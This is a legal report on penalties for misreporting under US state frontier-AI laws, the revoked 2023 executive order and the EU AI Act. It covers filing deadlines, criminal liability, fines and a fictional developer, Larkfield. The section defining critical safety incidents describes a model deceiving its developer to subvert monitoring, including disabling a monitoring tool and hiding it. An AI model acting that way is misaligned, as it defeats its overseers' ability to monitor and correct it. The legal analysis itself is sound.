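# Penalties for false, late or missing frontier AI notifications

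## What must frontier AI developers report, and how can a report fail?

A frontier AI notification is any report, filing or answer that a law requires the developer of a highly capable AI model to give a public authority. Depending on the law, it may describe a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data), an assessment of the model's dangers, or an accident. Governments began to demand such notifications in 2023, because a few private companies hold most of the information that governments want about these models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that the major developers already published safety documents voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

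Misreporting means submitting a false, misleading, incomplete or late notification, or none at all. California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on civil penalties, which a court orders a company to pay to the state without a criminal conviction. The EU AI Act relies mainly on administrative fines, which a public authority, here the European Commission, imposes itself and a court can review. The federal statute behind the 2023 US executive order also provides for criminal liability, which means that a prosecutor can charge a company or a person with an offense and a court can punish them on conviction, including with prison for a person.

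### The duties and their deadlines

The three state laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The EU AI Act uses a different category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs to it if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

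| Law | Who reports | To whom | What | By when | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order: survey | Companies developing or planning the most capable models | US Bureau of Industry and Security | Answers to a mandatory survey | One survey, issued January 26, 2024 | Order revoked January 20, 2025 |
| 2023 executive order: proposed rule | US persons with a training run above 10^26 operations or a very large computing cluster, under way or planned within six months | US Bureau of Industry and Security | Quarterly notification, then answers to the bureau's questions | April 15, July 15, October 15, January 15; answers within 30 days | Never took effect |
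| EU AI Act | Provider of a model that meets the systemic-risk criterion | European Commission | Notification that the model meets it | Without delay, at most two weeks | In force since August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a model with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay | In force since August 2, 2025 |
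| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | A suitable authority, such as the police | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | In force |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | In force |
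| California SB 53 | Frontier developer; large ones must also publish a safety framework | The public, on the developer's website | Transparency report for each new model | By the time of deployment; framework changes within 30 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if danger is imminent | Starts January 1, 2027 |
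| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | The same office | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or as agreed | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | The same office | Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state; renewal every two years | Starts January 1, 2027 |
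| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if danger is imminent | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Emergency management agency | Disclosure statement; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Statement yearly; summaries every three months, or on another schedule | Starts January 1, 2027 |
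| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Emergency management agency and attorney general; the public | Independent auditor's report, redacted | Within 30 days of receiving it | Starts January 1, 2028 |

The executive order, the oldest of the five, was signed by President Biden on October 30, 2023. It directed the Department of Commerce to collect information under the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president question companies about industries on which national defense depends. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security first sent out a survey. In September 2024 it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required companies to declare each quarter the training runs and computing clusters they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have asked about security during training, who held the model's weights (the numbers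 that are adjusted in training and make up the finished model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Companies would have had 14 days to revise incomplete answers and seven to respond to requests for clarification. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, before the rule was final, so no quarterly report ever came due.

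Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives a provider two weeks to file a notification, counted from the day its model meets the criterion or the day it becomes known that the model will meet it. A provider that has planned a large enough training run may therefore owe the notification before the run is over. The provider can argue in the same filing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Act sets no fixed number of days for reporting serious incidents. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets deadlines that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The AI Office can also request documents and information, by a deadline it sets for each request.

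California's frontier AI safety law was the first in any US state. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The law's least familiar duty is to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of models. A company can use a new model internally long before it sells access to anyone, and a transparency report is due only at deployment, so the summary may be the only account of that model the state receives. California lets the company replace the three-month interval between summaries with any other reasonable schedule that it communicates in writing, whereas New York's department has to agree to the change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises large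 developers to consider negotiating for fewer summaries.

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, before the law took effect. According to the bill text on the New York State Senate's website, the amendments repeal and replace the 2025 article, so commentary on the original bill is no longer reliable. The new text closely follows California's law, but Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* identifies two limits that California's law lacks. The New York law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities engaged in academic research.

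New York also added a disclosure statement. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement names the company, its offices and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, while a publicly traded company must list only holders of 50 percent or more. The developer must file a new statement immediately if the model changes ownership or the reported facts change materially.

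Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It copies the disclosure statement, with yearly renewal, and adds an annual independent third-party audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the audit and the published safety framework until January 1, 2028. It sets no such delay for incident reports, transparency reports or internal-use summaries, so those requirements start when the Act takes effect a year earlier.

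None of the three states requires a developer to announce a training run. The disclosure statement identifies the company and its owners, the transparency report is due when the model is released, and the other filings cover risks and accidents. Since the executive order was revoked, the European law is the only one of these laws under which a government should learn of a very large model during training.

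The state duties may change. All three laws let a developer meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one. Davis Wright Tremaine also warns that the California and New York laws could be prime targets for the federal agencies that President Trump has told to challenge state AI laws.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours apply only to a critical safety incident, which California, New York and Illinois define in the same four limbs:

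- Someone without authorization gains access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them (copies them out of the company), and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

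"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the developer's building, storing, using or deploying the model. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model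 did not materially contribute.

These are high thresholds. Stealing a model's weights without hurting anyone is not a critical safety incident under the part of the definition that covers weights, however valuable or dangerous the model is. The California Legislature used a wider version in the same bill's chapter on whistleblowers, where unauthorized access that leads only to property damage is enough. That version helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not change the company's duty to report.

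The deception category is the only one that requires no harm, so it is the most likely to apply before a disaster. It also requires the most judgment. When a model disables a monitoring tool and conceals the fact, the developer's own staff are the first to decide whether this was deception or a malfunction, and whether it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The EU AI Act defines "serious incident" more broadly. The term covers a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

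### Five ways for a notification to fail

To illustrate the kinds of misreporting, suppose that a fictional company, Larkfield, is a large frontier developer with offices in California and New York, and that the New York law has taken effect.

Larkfield tells California in a quarterly summary that its internal model never evaded monitoring in tests, but the testers' record shows that it did so in three of forty trials. An official could find out that the summary is false only by obtaining the record or hearing from someone who has read it. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, but they excuse a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An investigator therefore needs evidence of what Larkfield knew as well as what the tests showed.

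A misleading report is even harder to catch, because every sentence in it may be true. Larkfield writes that outside evaluators examined its new model and found no dangerous capability. This is true, but the company gave them an early version, and the one its engineers now use is much stronger. An official who called the evaluators would hear that the statement was correct, and would have to know about the second version to see the problem.

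Some incomplete reports are easier to spot than others. If Larkfield reports an incident to California and leaves blank whether it involved internal use of the model, which the state's reporting mechanism has to cover, the gap is easy to see. But if Larkfield carried out three risk assessments during the quarter and summarizes only two, nothing in the filing shows that one is missing. In places, the law also leaves it unclear what counts as incomplete. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it describes and justifies the redaction as far as those concerns permit and keeps the full text for five years. A developer that learns more about an incident after its first report "may" file an amended one, but none of the three laws expressly requires it to.

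Suppose next that Larkfield's engineers read server logs on a Monday that make it reasonable to believe a critical safety incident has occurred. The company's lawyers deliberate, and New York receives the report on the Friday of the following week. The report is late, but the department can see only when it arrived. The evidence of when the reporting period began is in Larkfield's logs and messages. California counts from the discovery of the incident, so a developer could argue that it had discovered nothing until its inquiry was over. New York counts from either a determination that an incident has occurred or the moment the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the second test. A slow inquiry is therefore a weaker excuse in those two states. Quarterly summaries and renewed disclosure statements have known due dates, so an official can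 see when one is late without investigating.

A missing disclosure statement is easier to notice than a missing incident report. If Larkfield never files its disclosure statement, its name will be absent from the list of filers that New York has to publish, and any competitor or journalist can notice the gap. If it has an incident and doesn't report it, there is no open file or known due date to reveal the omission. Members of the public can also report incidents, but only if they know about them. Outsiders will learn little from the official record, because California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. The first annual report on incidents, which the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists as due on January 1, 2027, will contain only anonymized and aggregated information. An incident that harms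 nobody outside the company may therefore be known only to the staff who dealt with it. California and Illinois protect certain employees who speak up, but New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

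## What could the US federal government do to a company that misreported under the 2023 executive order?

Executive Order 14110 contained no penalty for misreporting. An executive order instructs the president's officials, and only Congress can make it a crime for a company to ignore a question or answer it falsely. The government therefore had to rely on older statutes. The Defense Production Act of 1950 makes it a crime to willfully refuse to supply information, and a general criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency. The maximum fine for a company under the Defense Production Act is probably $200,000, although lawyers and officials usually give it as $10,000. The fine for a lie could be $500,000 or more. In either case, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company acted willfully.

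### The legal basis for the reports

Section 4.2(a) of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models" had to report, as did anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained, widely applicable model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

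The order cited the Defense Production Act as its authority. Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as the president considers necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes obtaining information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. President Obama delegated the power to the Department of Commerce in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and the department passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

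Before the government can use this power, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must be sure that no other responsible agency already has adequate data. The 2012 delegation, reprinted in the U.S. Code, also applies the scope and purpose condition to the subpoena power.

The bureau issued its survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90 days ran out, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Existing regulations for such surveys, in Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require anyone who receives one to return a complete answer by the stated deadline. They repeat the sanctions of the Defense Production Act without adding any.

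The proposed rule of September 2024 would have added section 702.7 to these regulations. The draft in the Federal Register contains no penalty clause. It would have required quarterly notifications on listed topics, with deadlines of 30 days for answers, 14 for corrections and seven for clarifications. The bureau could have returned an incomplete filing repeatedly until nothing was missing. The draft also borrowed a definition of "knowledge" from the export-control regulations but never used the word in the duties it set out, so it did not settle what a company had to know before it broke the rule.

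This correction procedure would have protected careless companies, since one that left a question blank could expect a notice and two more weeks to correct it before any prosecution. It would also have helped prosecutors later, because a company that ignored a written notice listing its omissions could hardly claim that it had misunderstood its duty.

### What happens to a company that does not answer

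Under section 705(c), any person who "willfully fails to perform any act required" by the section, or by a rule or order under it, commits a crime. The maximum penalty is a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Companies count as persons, although only their employees can go to prison. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000 in 1992. The U.S. Code section titled *Penalties* sets the same maximum fine and prison term, but it punishes violations of the part of the Act that lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', not the withholding of information.

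In criminal law, "willfully" generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, even without knowing which statute it broke. A company has not acted willfully if its staff miscounted the days before a deadline or, in most cases, if it disagreed in good faith with the bureau about what a question covered. A company that discussed the deadline internally and decided to let it pass has acted willfully, and answering a month later would not undo the offense, though it would make a prosecution much less likely.

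Section 705(c) fits false answers less well because it does not mention truth. A prosecutor could argue that a company that supplies false information has failed to supply the information required. But the false-statement statute covers false answers directly and carries a heavier penalty.

Before any prosecution, the bureau can subpoena the company for documents or testimony. If the company refuses, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply. Disobeying that order is contempt of court, for which the Defense Production Act sets no maximum fine. A judge can impose a daily fine and raise it until the company complies, so a company that held out for long could owe far more than the criminal maximum. Under section 706, the government can also apply directly for an injunction, without a subpoena, if the president believes that someone has violated the Act or is about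 to. The court must issue an order once the government has proved its case.

Both routes work best when the bureau knows that a company is withholding information, and are of little use against a company whose training run the bureau has never heard of. The bureau also cannot go to court by itself, because section 706 puts all litigation under the supervision and control of the Attorney General. An official who wanted to take a late filer to court would first have had to persuade the Department of Justice.

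### What counts as a criminal lie

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a felony to make a materially false statement to the government, to use a document one knows contains such a statement, or to conceal a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". The maximum prison term is five years, or eight if the offense involves terrorism.

The lie must concern a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a case about a man who falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped, the Supreme Court held that "jurisdiction" covers any matter on which an agency has authority to act, including by investigating. Answers to the bureau's survey would easily qualify. A report to California or New York ordinarily would not, because a state agency receives and acts on it.

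Section 1001 applies to voluntary and unsworn statements as well as compulsory ones. It applied in *Rodgers* even though nobody had required the man to call the FBI. A developer that volunteers a false test result to the federal officials responsible for AI testing therefore commits the same offense as one that reports it in a mandatory survey.

A false statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the agency's decision, or could influence it, even if it doesn't actually do so. Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer, had received the 2024 survey and answered that its testers had found no ability in its model to help with biological weapons, when they had found one. The answer would be material even if no official read it, because the bureau wanted such results to decide whether the defense industry could safely use a model. A mistake in an office address probably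 would not be material.

The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant acted knowingly and willfully, not just carelessly. The defendant must have known that the statement was false and, as the Department of Justice has accepted since 2014, that making it was unlawful.

This is especially difficult with large companies. A company is criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. But at Larkfield an engineer may know the test results while a lawyer who has never seen them signs the report, and both may be honest. Courts have mostly been reluctant to infer an intent to deceive by combining what different honest employees knew. A prosecutor would therefore look for one person who knew the answer was false and still let the company submit it.

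### Silence, delay and half-truths

Saying nothing is usually not a crime under section 1001. In *United States v. Woodward* (1985), the Supreme Court discussed a traveler who brings a large sum of cash into the country, is never asked about it and does not file the required report. He can violate the currency-reporting law, the Court explained, but not section 1001, because he has made no false statement and used no trick, scheme or device. If a developer simply never told the bureau about a training run, the government could likewise charge it with a misdemeanor under section 705(c), but not with the section 1001 felony.

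A concealment conviction also requires a duty to disclose. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned the concealment convictions of an official who had told ethics advisers some facts and left out others, because no specific rule obliged him to disclose the rest. A mandatory survey that asks for all red-team results creates such a duty, so a company that omits results from one runs a much greater risk than a company that omits them from a voluntary briefing, which creates no such duty.

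Under the proposed rule, the possible penalty for hiding a training run would have depended on whether the company had notified the bureau before. A company that had notified once and then had nothing further to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters, and a false confirmation could have been a felony because it is a false statement. A company that had never notified the bureau would have had nothing to confirm, so it would have risked only the misdemeanor for hiding a run, although its conduct would arguably have been worse.

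A late report isn't a false statement unless the company lies about the dates. If Larkfield learned of a security breach in March and told the bureau in June that it had just discovered it, the lie would be a crime under section 1001, but the delay itself could only violate section 705(c).

The law is most uncertain for statements that are literally true but misleading. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a similar statute on false statements to banks does not cover them. Section 1001 is somewhat broader, since it also covers fraudulent statements and schemes to conceal. If Larkfield reported only the clean evaluation of its outdated model, a prosecutor would probably have to charge a scheme to conceal. The charge would be stronger if the survey had asked about the current model.

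### How large the fine can be

The general criminal fines statute, 18 U.S.C. 3571, raises the maximum fine for almost every federal offense. It sets maximums according to the seriousness of the crime, and the highest applicable amount counts, even if the law that defines the offense gives a lower one, unless that law exempts itself by specific reference. Section 705 contains no such exemption. A crime with a maximum of one year in prison is a Class A misdemeanor, for which an organization can be fined up to $200,000.

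| Offense | Maximum for a company | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Willfully failing to answer: figure in section 705(c) alone | $10,000 | $10,000 and one year in prison |
| The same offense under the general fines statute | $200,000, or twice the gain or loss if greater | $100,000, or twice the gain or loss if greater, and one year in prison |
| False statement under section 1001 | $500,000, or twice the gain or loss if greater | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if greater, and normally five years in prison |
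| Disobeying a court order to answer | No maximum in the Defense Production Act | No maximum in the Defense Production Act; detention is possible |

The $10,000 figure persists because official documents repeat it. A rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, gives $10,000 as the maximum "provided by" the Defense Production Act, which is accurate if that Act is read by itself. A defendant could argue, though weakly, that Congress meant $10,000 to be the limit because it chose that figure in 1992, when the general fines statute already existed. The fines statute specifies how Congress can create an exemption, and Congress did not do so.

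According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to none in April 2026 would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000. If the general fines statute applies, this change matters less than it appears to, because the maximum is already $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company.

A court could impose a large fine only under the rule that allows up to twice the gross financial gain anyone made from the offense, or twice the gross financial loss it caused to someone other than the defendant. If a lie had won Larkfield a contract worth $50 million in gross gain, the maximum would be $100 million. The Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that a jury must find the facts that raise a maximum criminal fine, so prosecutors would have to prove the gain beyond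 a reasonable doubt. A judge can also refuse to apply the rule if the calculation would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

Proving the gain would have been especially hard under the executive order. Neither section 4.2 nor the proposed rule allowed the bureau to stop a training run or block a release, and the Defense Production Act kept companies' answers confidential in most circumstances. Hiding an alarming test result therefore would not clearly have earned a company more than reporting it. A prosecutor would have needed to identify a specific gain, such as a defense contract that the company would have lost if officials had known about the result.

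Each violation can bring a separate fine. A company that willfully missed four quarterly notifications, for example, could have faced four charges and up to $800,000 in total fines, even without proof of any gain.

### The paperwork defense

A company that refused to answer might have escaped punishment through the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits the forms federal agencies can impose on the public. Under the Act, the government cannot penalize anyone for failing to comply with a "collection of information" that lacks a valid control number from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The agency must also tell respondents about this protection. This is a complete defense that a company can raise at any stage, including in court.

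The bureau intended to use an existing number, 0694-0119, which the office had approved for surveys of industries important to national security. It estimated that the AI reports would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, which is about 330 hours each for 15 companies. It believed that this did not require changing the estimates in the existing approval.

A company could have argued that the bureau's existing approval didn't cover the AI reports. The Federal Register describes the existing surveys as mostly about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, with a few non-standard questions for particular industries. Quarterly reports on red-team tests and the protection of model weights go well beyond this, and an agency needs new approval to materially change an approved collection. The bureau could have replied that the approval expressly covered assessments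 of critical technologies, and that AI is a critical technology.

The defense has limits. The Paperwork Reduction Act generally applies only when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. So few companies were above the bureau's thresholds that a survey of the leading developers could have fallen outside the Act. A general rule like the proposed one would more easily have been covered, because the office's regulations treat a requirement in a rule of general application as reaching ten or more people. The defense is also for failing to comply, and courts have generally not let people who lied on a form use it, so it offers more to a company that stays silent than to one that files a false report.

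### Could the Defense Production Act support AI reporting at all?

A company could also have argued that the bureau had no power to demand the information. The president may demand information to administer the Defense Production Act, so the argument would have depended on whether the safety of commercial AI models is related closely enough to defense production.

The bureau argued that it does. It said that manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software. The government therefore needed to know how many companies could supply advanced models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether attackers could disable or manipulate them. It also wanted to prepare the defense industry for the possibility that foreign adversaries or terrorists would use such models to develop weapons. The Act's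 wording supports the bureau's argument. Its definition of national defense includes homeland security and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the protection of critical infrastructure, and section 705 lets the president decide whether information is needed.

The opposing argument is that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, and the order used it to supervise a product. Asking whether a chatbot could help a terrorist is much less clearly a study of industrial capacity than counting the companies that can build advanced models, because the danger doesn't depend on whether the Pentagon buys the chatbot. A study also normally ends, whereas the quarterly reports would have continued for as long as a company trained large models. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains more broadly that presidents of both parties have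 used an ever-expanding definition of national defense to intervene in the economy. He mainly discusses subsidies, but the objection also applies to demands for information.

No court decided the question before President Trump revoked the order. A recent ruling had helped the objectors. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. The Court has also required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance, but spending 5,000 hours a year answering questions is a modest burden by that standard. The one-time survey of January 2024 had a stronger legal basis than the permanent reporting system would have had, because it more closely resembled the industry studies that Congress approved in 2003.

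A company could have been punished for false answers even if the government had no right to demand them. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a union officer's conviction for a false statement without deciding whether the government had been entitled to demand the statement. A person who thinks a question is unlawful can refuse to answer and challenge it in court, but cannot lawfully answer it falsely. A developer that doubted the government's authority under the Defense Production Act could therefore have refused the survey and defended itself on that ground, but it would have lost that defense if it had sent in false answers.

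### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Three days later, he signed a second order directing agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new AI policy. Developers no longer have to report to the government under section 4.2 of the revoked order.

Under section 706 of the Defense Production Act, revoking the order does not prevent prosecution for violations that companies had already committed. The usual time limit for federal crimes is five years, so if a company knowingly gave a false answer to the survey in February 2024, prosecutors could charge it until February 2029. Section 1001 doesn't depend on the order and still covers what developers tell federal agencies.

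A president could also revive the reports, provided that the Defense Production Act remains in force. Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950. Section 705 is not among the four permanent provisions listed by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The temporary provisions were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but a draft of a temporary funding law moved that date to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House took up the Senate's text, including a division of such extensions, on September 1 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the law the next day, according to GovConWire's trade news report *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

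CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on November 30 that lawmakers had no clear plan for funding the government after December 11, although the White House had suggested another temporary measure that could run until March 31. If Congress does not renew the Defense Production Act in time, it could lapse, as it did in October and November 2025. Section 705 lets the president keep collecting information for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. But section 705 itself expires with most of the Act, so a company could argue that the two extra years expire too.

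While the Act is in force, the bureau can send developers a new survey without a new law from Congress. It still surveys other industries. On November 16, 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement of a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to using additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) for defense.

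## When can the European Commission fine a developer for misreporting, and how much?

The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model (usually the company that developed it) for a missed notification, a late incident report or a false answer, even if the provider was only careless. Unlike American officials, it does not first have to persuade a prosecutor or a court. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover (total sales) in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026.

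### The four grounds for a fine

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's official online text, lists four grounds for a fine. The broadest is infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act. Article 101 does not list those provisions, but they must include the duties that the Act places on model providers. A provider therefore risks a fine if it sends the Article 52 notification after the two-week deadline or never sends it. It also risks one if it reports a serious incident late, although the Commission would have to show that the delay was "undue". If the Commission learns of an unnotified model in some other way, it can itself classify the model as one with systemic risk.

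A provider can also be liable for how it responds to the European Commission's questions. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any further information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines. The people authorized to represent the company must answer. Lawyers may answer for them, but the company remains fully responsible for what the lawyers send.

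The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring such a request or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Because misleading answers are covered, it could fine Larkfield for reporting only the clean evaluation of its outdated model, even if every sentence were true. It is unclear whether American law allows a penalty for such a report.

It is less clear whether this ground covers false information that the Commission did not formally request. Article 101 applies to a provider that failed to comply with a request "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", and those last words do not mention a request. Read alone, they would cover a lie told in an informal meeting. A company could reply that Article 91 ties these fines to formal requests. This matters because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, does much of its work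 informally. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the office's first tool of choice. The uncertainty matters less for a false notification or incident report, which would arguably infringe the duty to file it and carry the same maximum fine.

The European Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access to a model. The Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the provider's answers are insufficient for assessing compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission's procedural rules of July 20, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the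 evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. If the Commission asked for Larkfield's current model and received the outdated one, Larkfield would not have given the access requested.

The last ground for a fine is ignoring a measure the Commission has requested under Article 93. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk revealed by an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly cover documentation and foreign companies' EU representatives. The duties to notify a model and report incidents are in Articles 52 and 55, so to obtain an overdue report, the Commission would do better to request the information under Article 91 or fine the company for infringing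 the Act.

### Why carelessness is enough

All four grounds require that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". Article 101 does not define these words, but EU competition and data protection law use similar ones. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about a property company's tenant records, the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not realize it was breaking the law. The authority need not show that the company's management took part in the conduct or knew about it. The Court would probably read Article 101 the same way.

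This makes the Commission's task much easier than that of an American prosecutor, who must prove willfulness. If an honest Larkfield lawyer signed a false report without having seen the test results, the Commission could argue that a company of Larkfield's size was negligent if it had no procedure for checking the report against the results. A miscounted deadline might also be negligent. A company would have a better defense if it had taken care and still made a mistake, such as underestimating a training run's computing power despite using a sound method.

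### How the Commission calculates the fine

The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million and 3 percent of turnover for larger companies. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Article 101 does not specify whether the cap applies to each infringement or to the combined fine when the Commission punishes several infringements in one decision.

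The AI Act does not specify which financial year counts as the preceding one. In *Britannia Alloys* (2007), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that similar words normally refer to the last full year before the Commission's decision, not before the infringement. The difference can be large for a fast-growing developer. If Larkfield sold €4 billion of services in 2026 and €12 billion in 2027, and the Commission fined it in 2028 for a false answer given in 2027, the 3% cap would be €360 million under the *Britannia Alloys* approach. Using the year before the false answer would give €120 million.

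It is also uncertain whose sales count when a larger company owns the developer. *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, treats the similar caps in Article 99 as percentages of the whole group's turnover. But Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers" and does not use the word "undertaking", which in EU competition law can include a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. A developer with a parent company could therefore argue that only its own sales count. The Commission could answer that Article 101 requires dissuasive fines, and that a percentage of one subsidiary's sales might not deter a large group.

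When setting a fine within the cap, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as proportionality. A company that hid a dangerous test result for three years should expect a larger fine than one that filed a routine document a week late. Article 101 provides no starting amount or formula, so nobody can calculate the difference in advance.

Article 101 gives small companies less protection than Article 99, which caps their fines at the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum. Under Article 101, the cap is always the higher of the two. In theory, a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined €15 million, although proportionality would make such a fine hard to defend in court.

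### When a false answer costs only 1 percent

Article 99(5), as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, sets a lower cap on fines for companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to national authorities or notified bodies (organizations that certify products) in reply to a request. The maximum is 1 percent of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher.

Which rule applies to a model provider depends on who is asking and what they are asking about. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so Article 101 covers what a company tells the Commission about its model. National authorities supervise most AI systems, the finished products that companies build with models, such as chatbots or hiring software. Article 99(5) covers false answers to those authorities.

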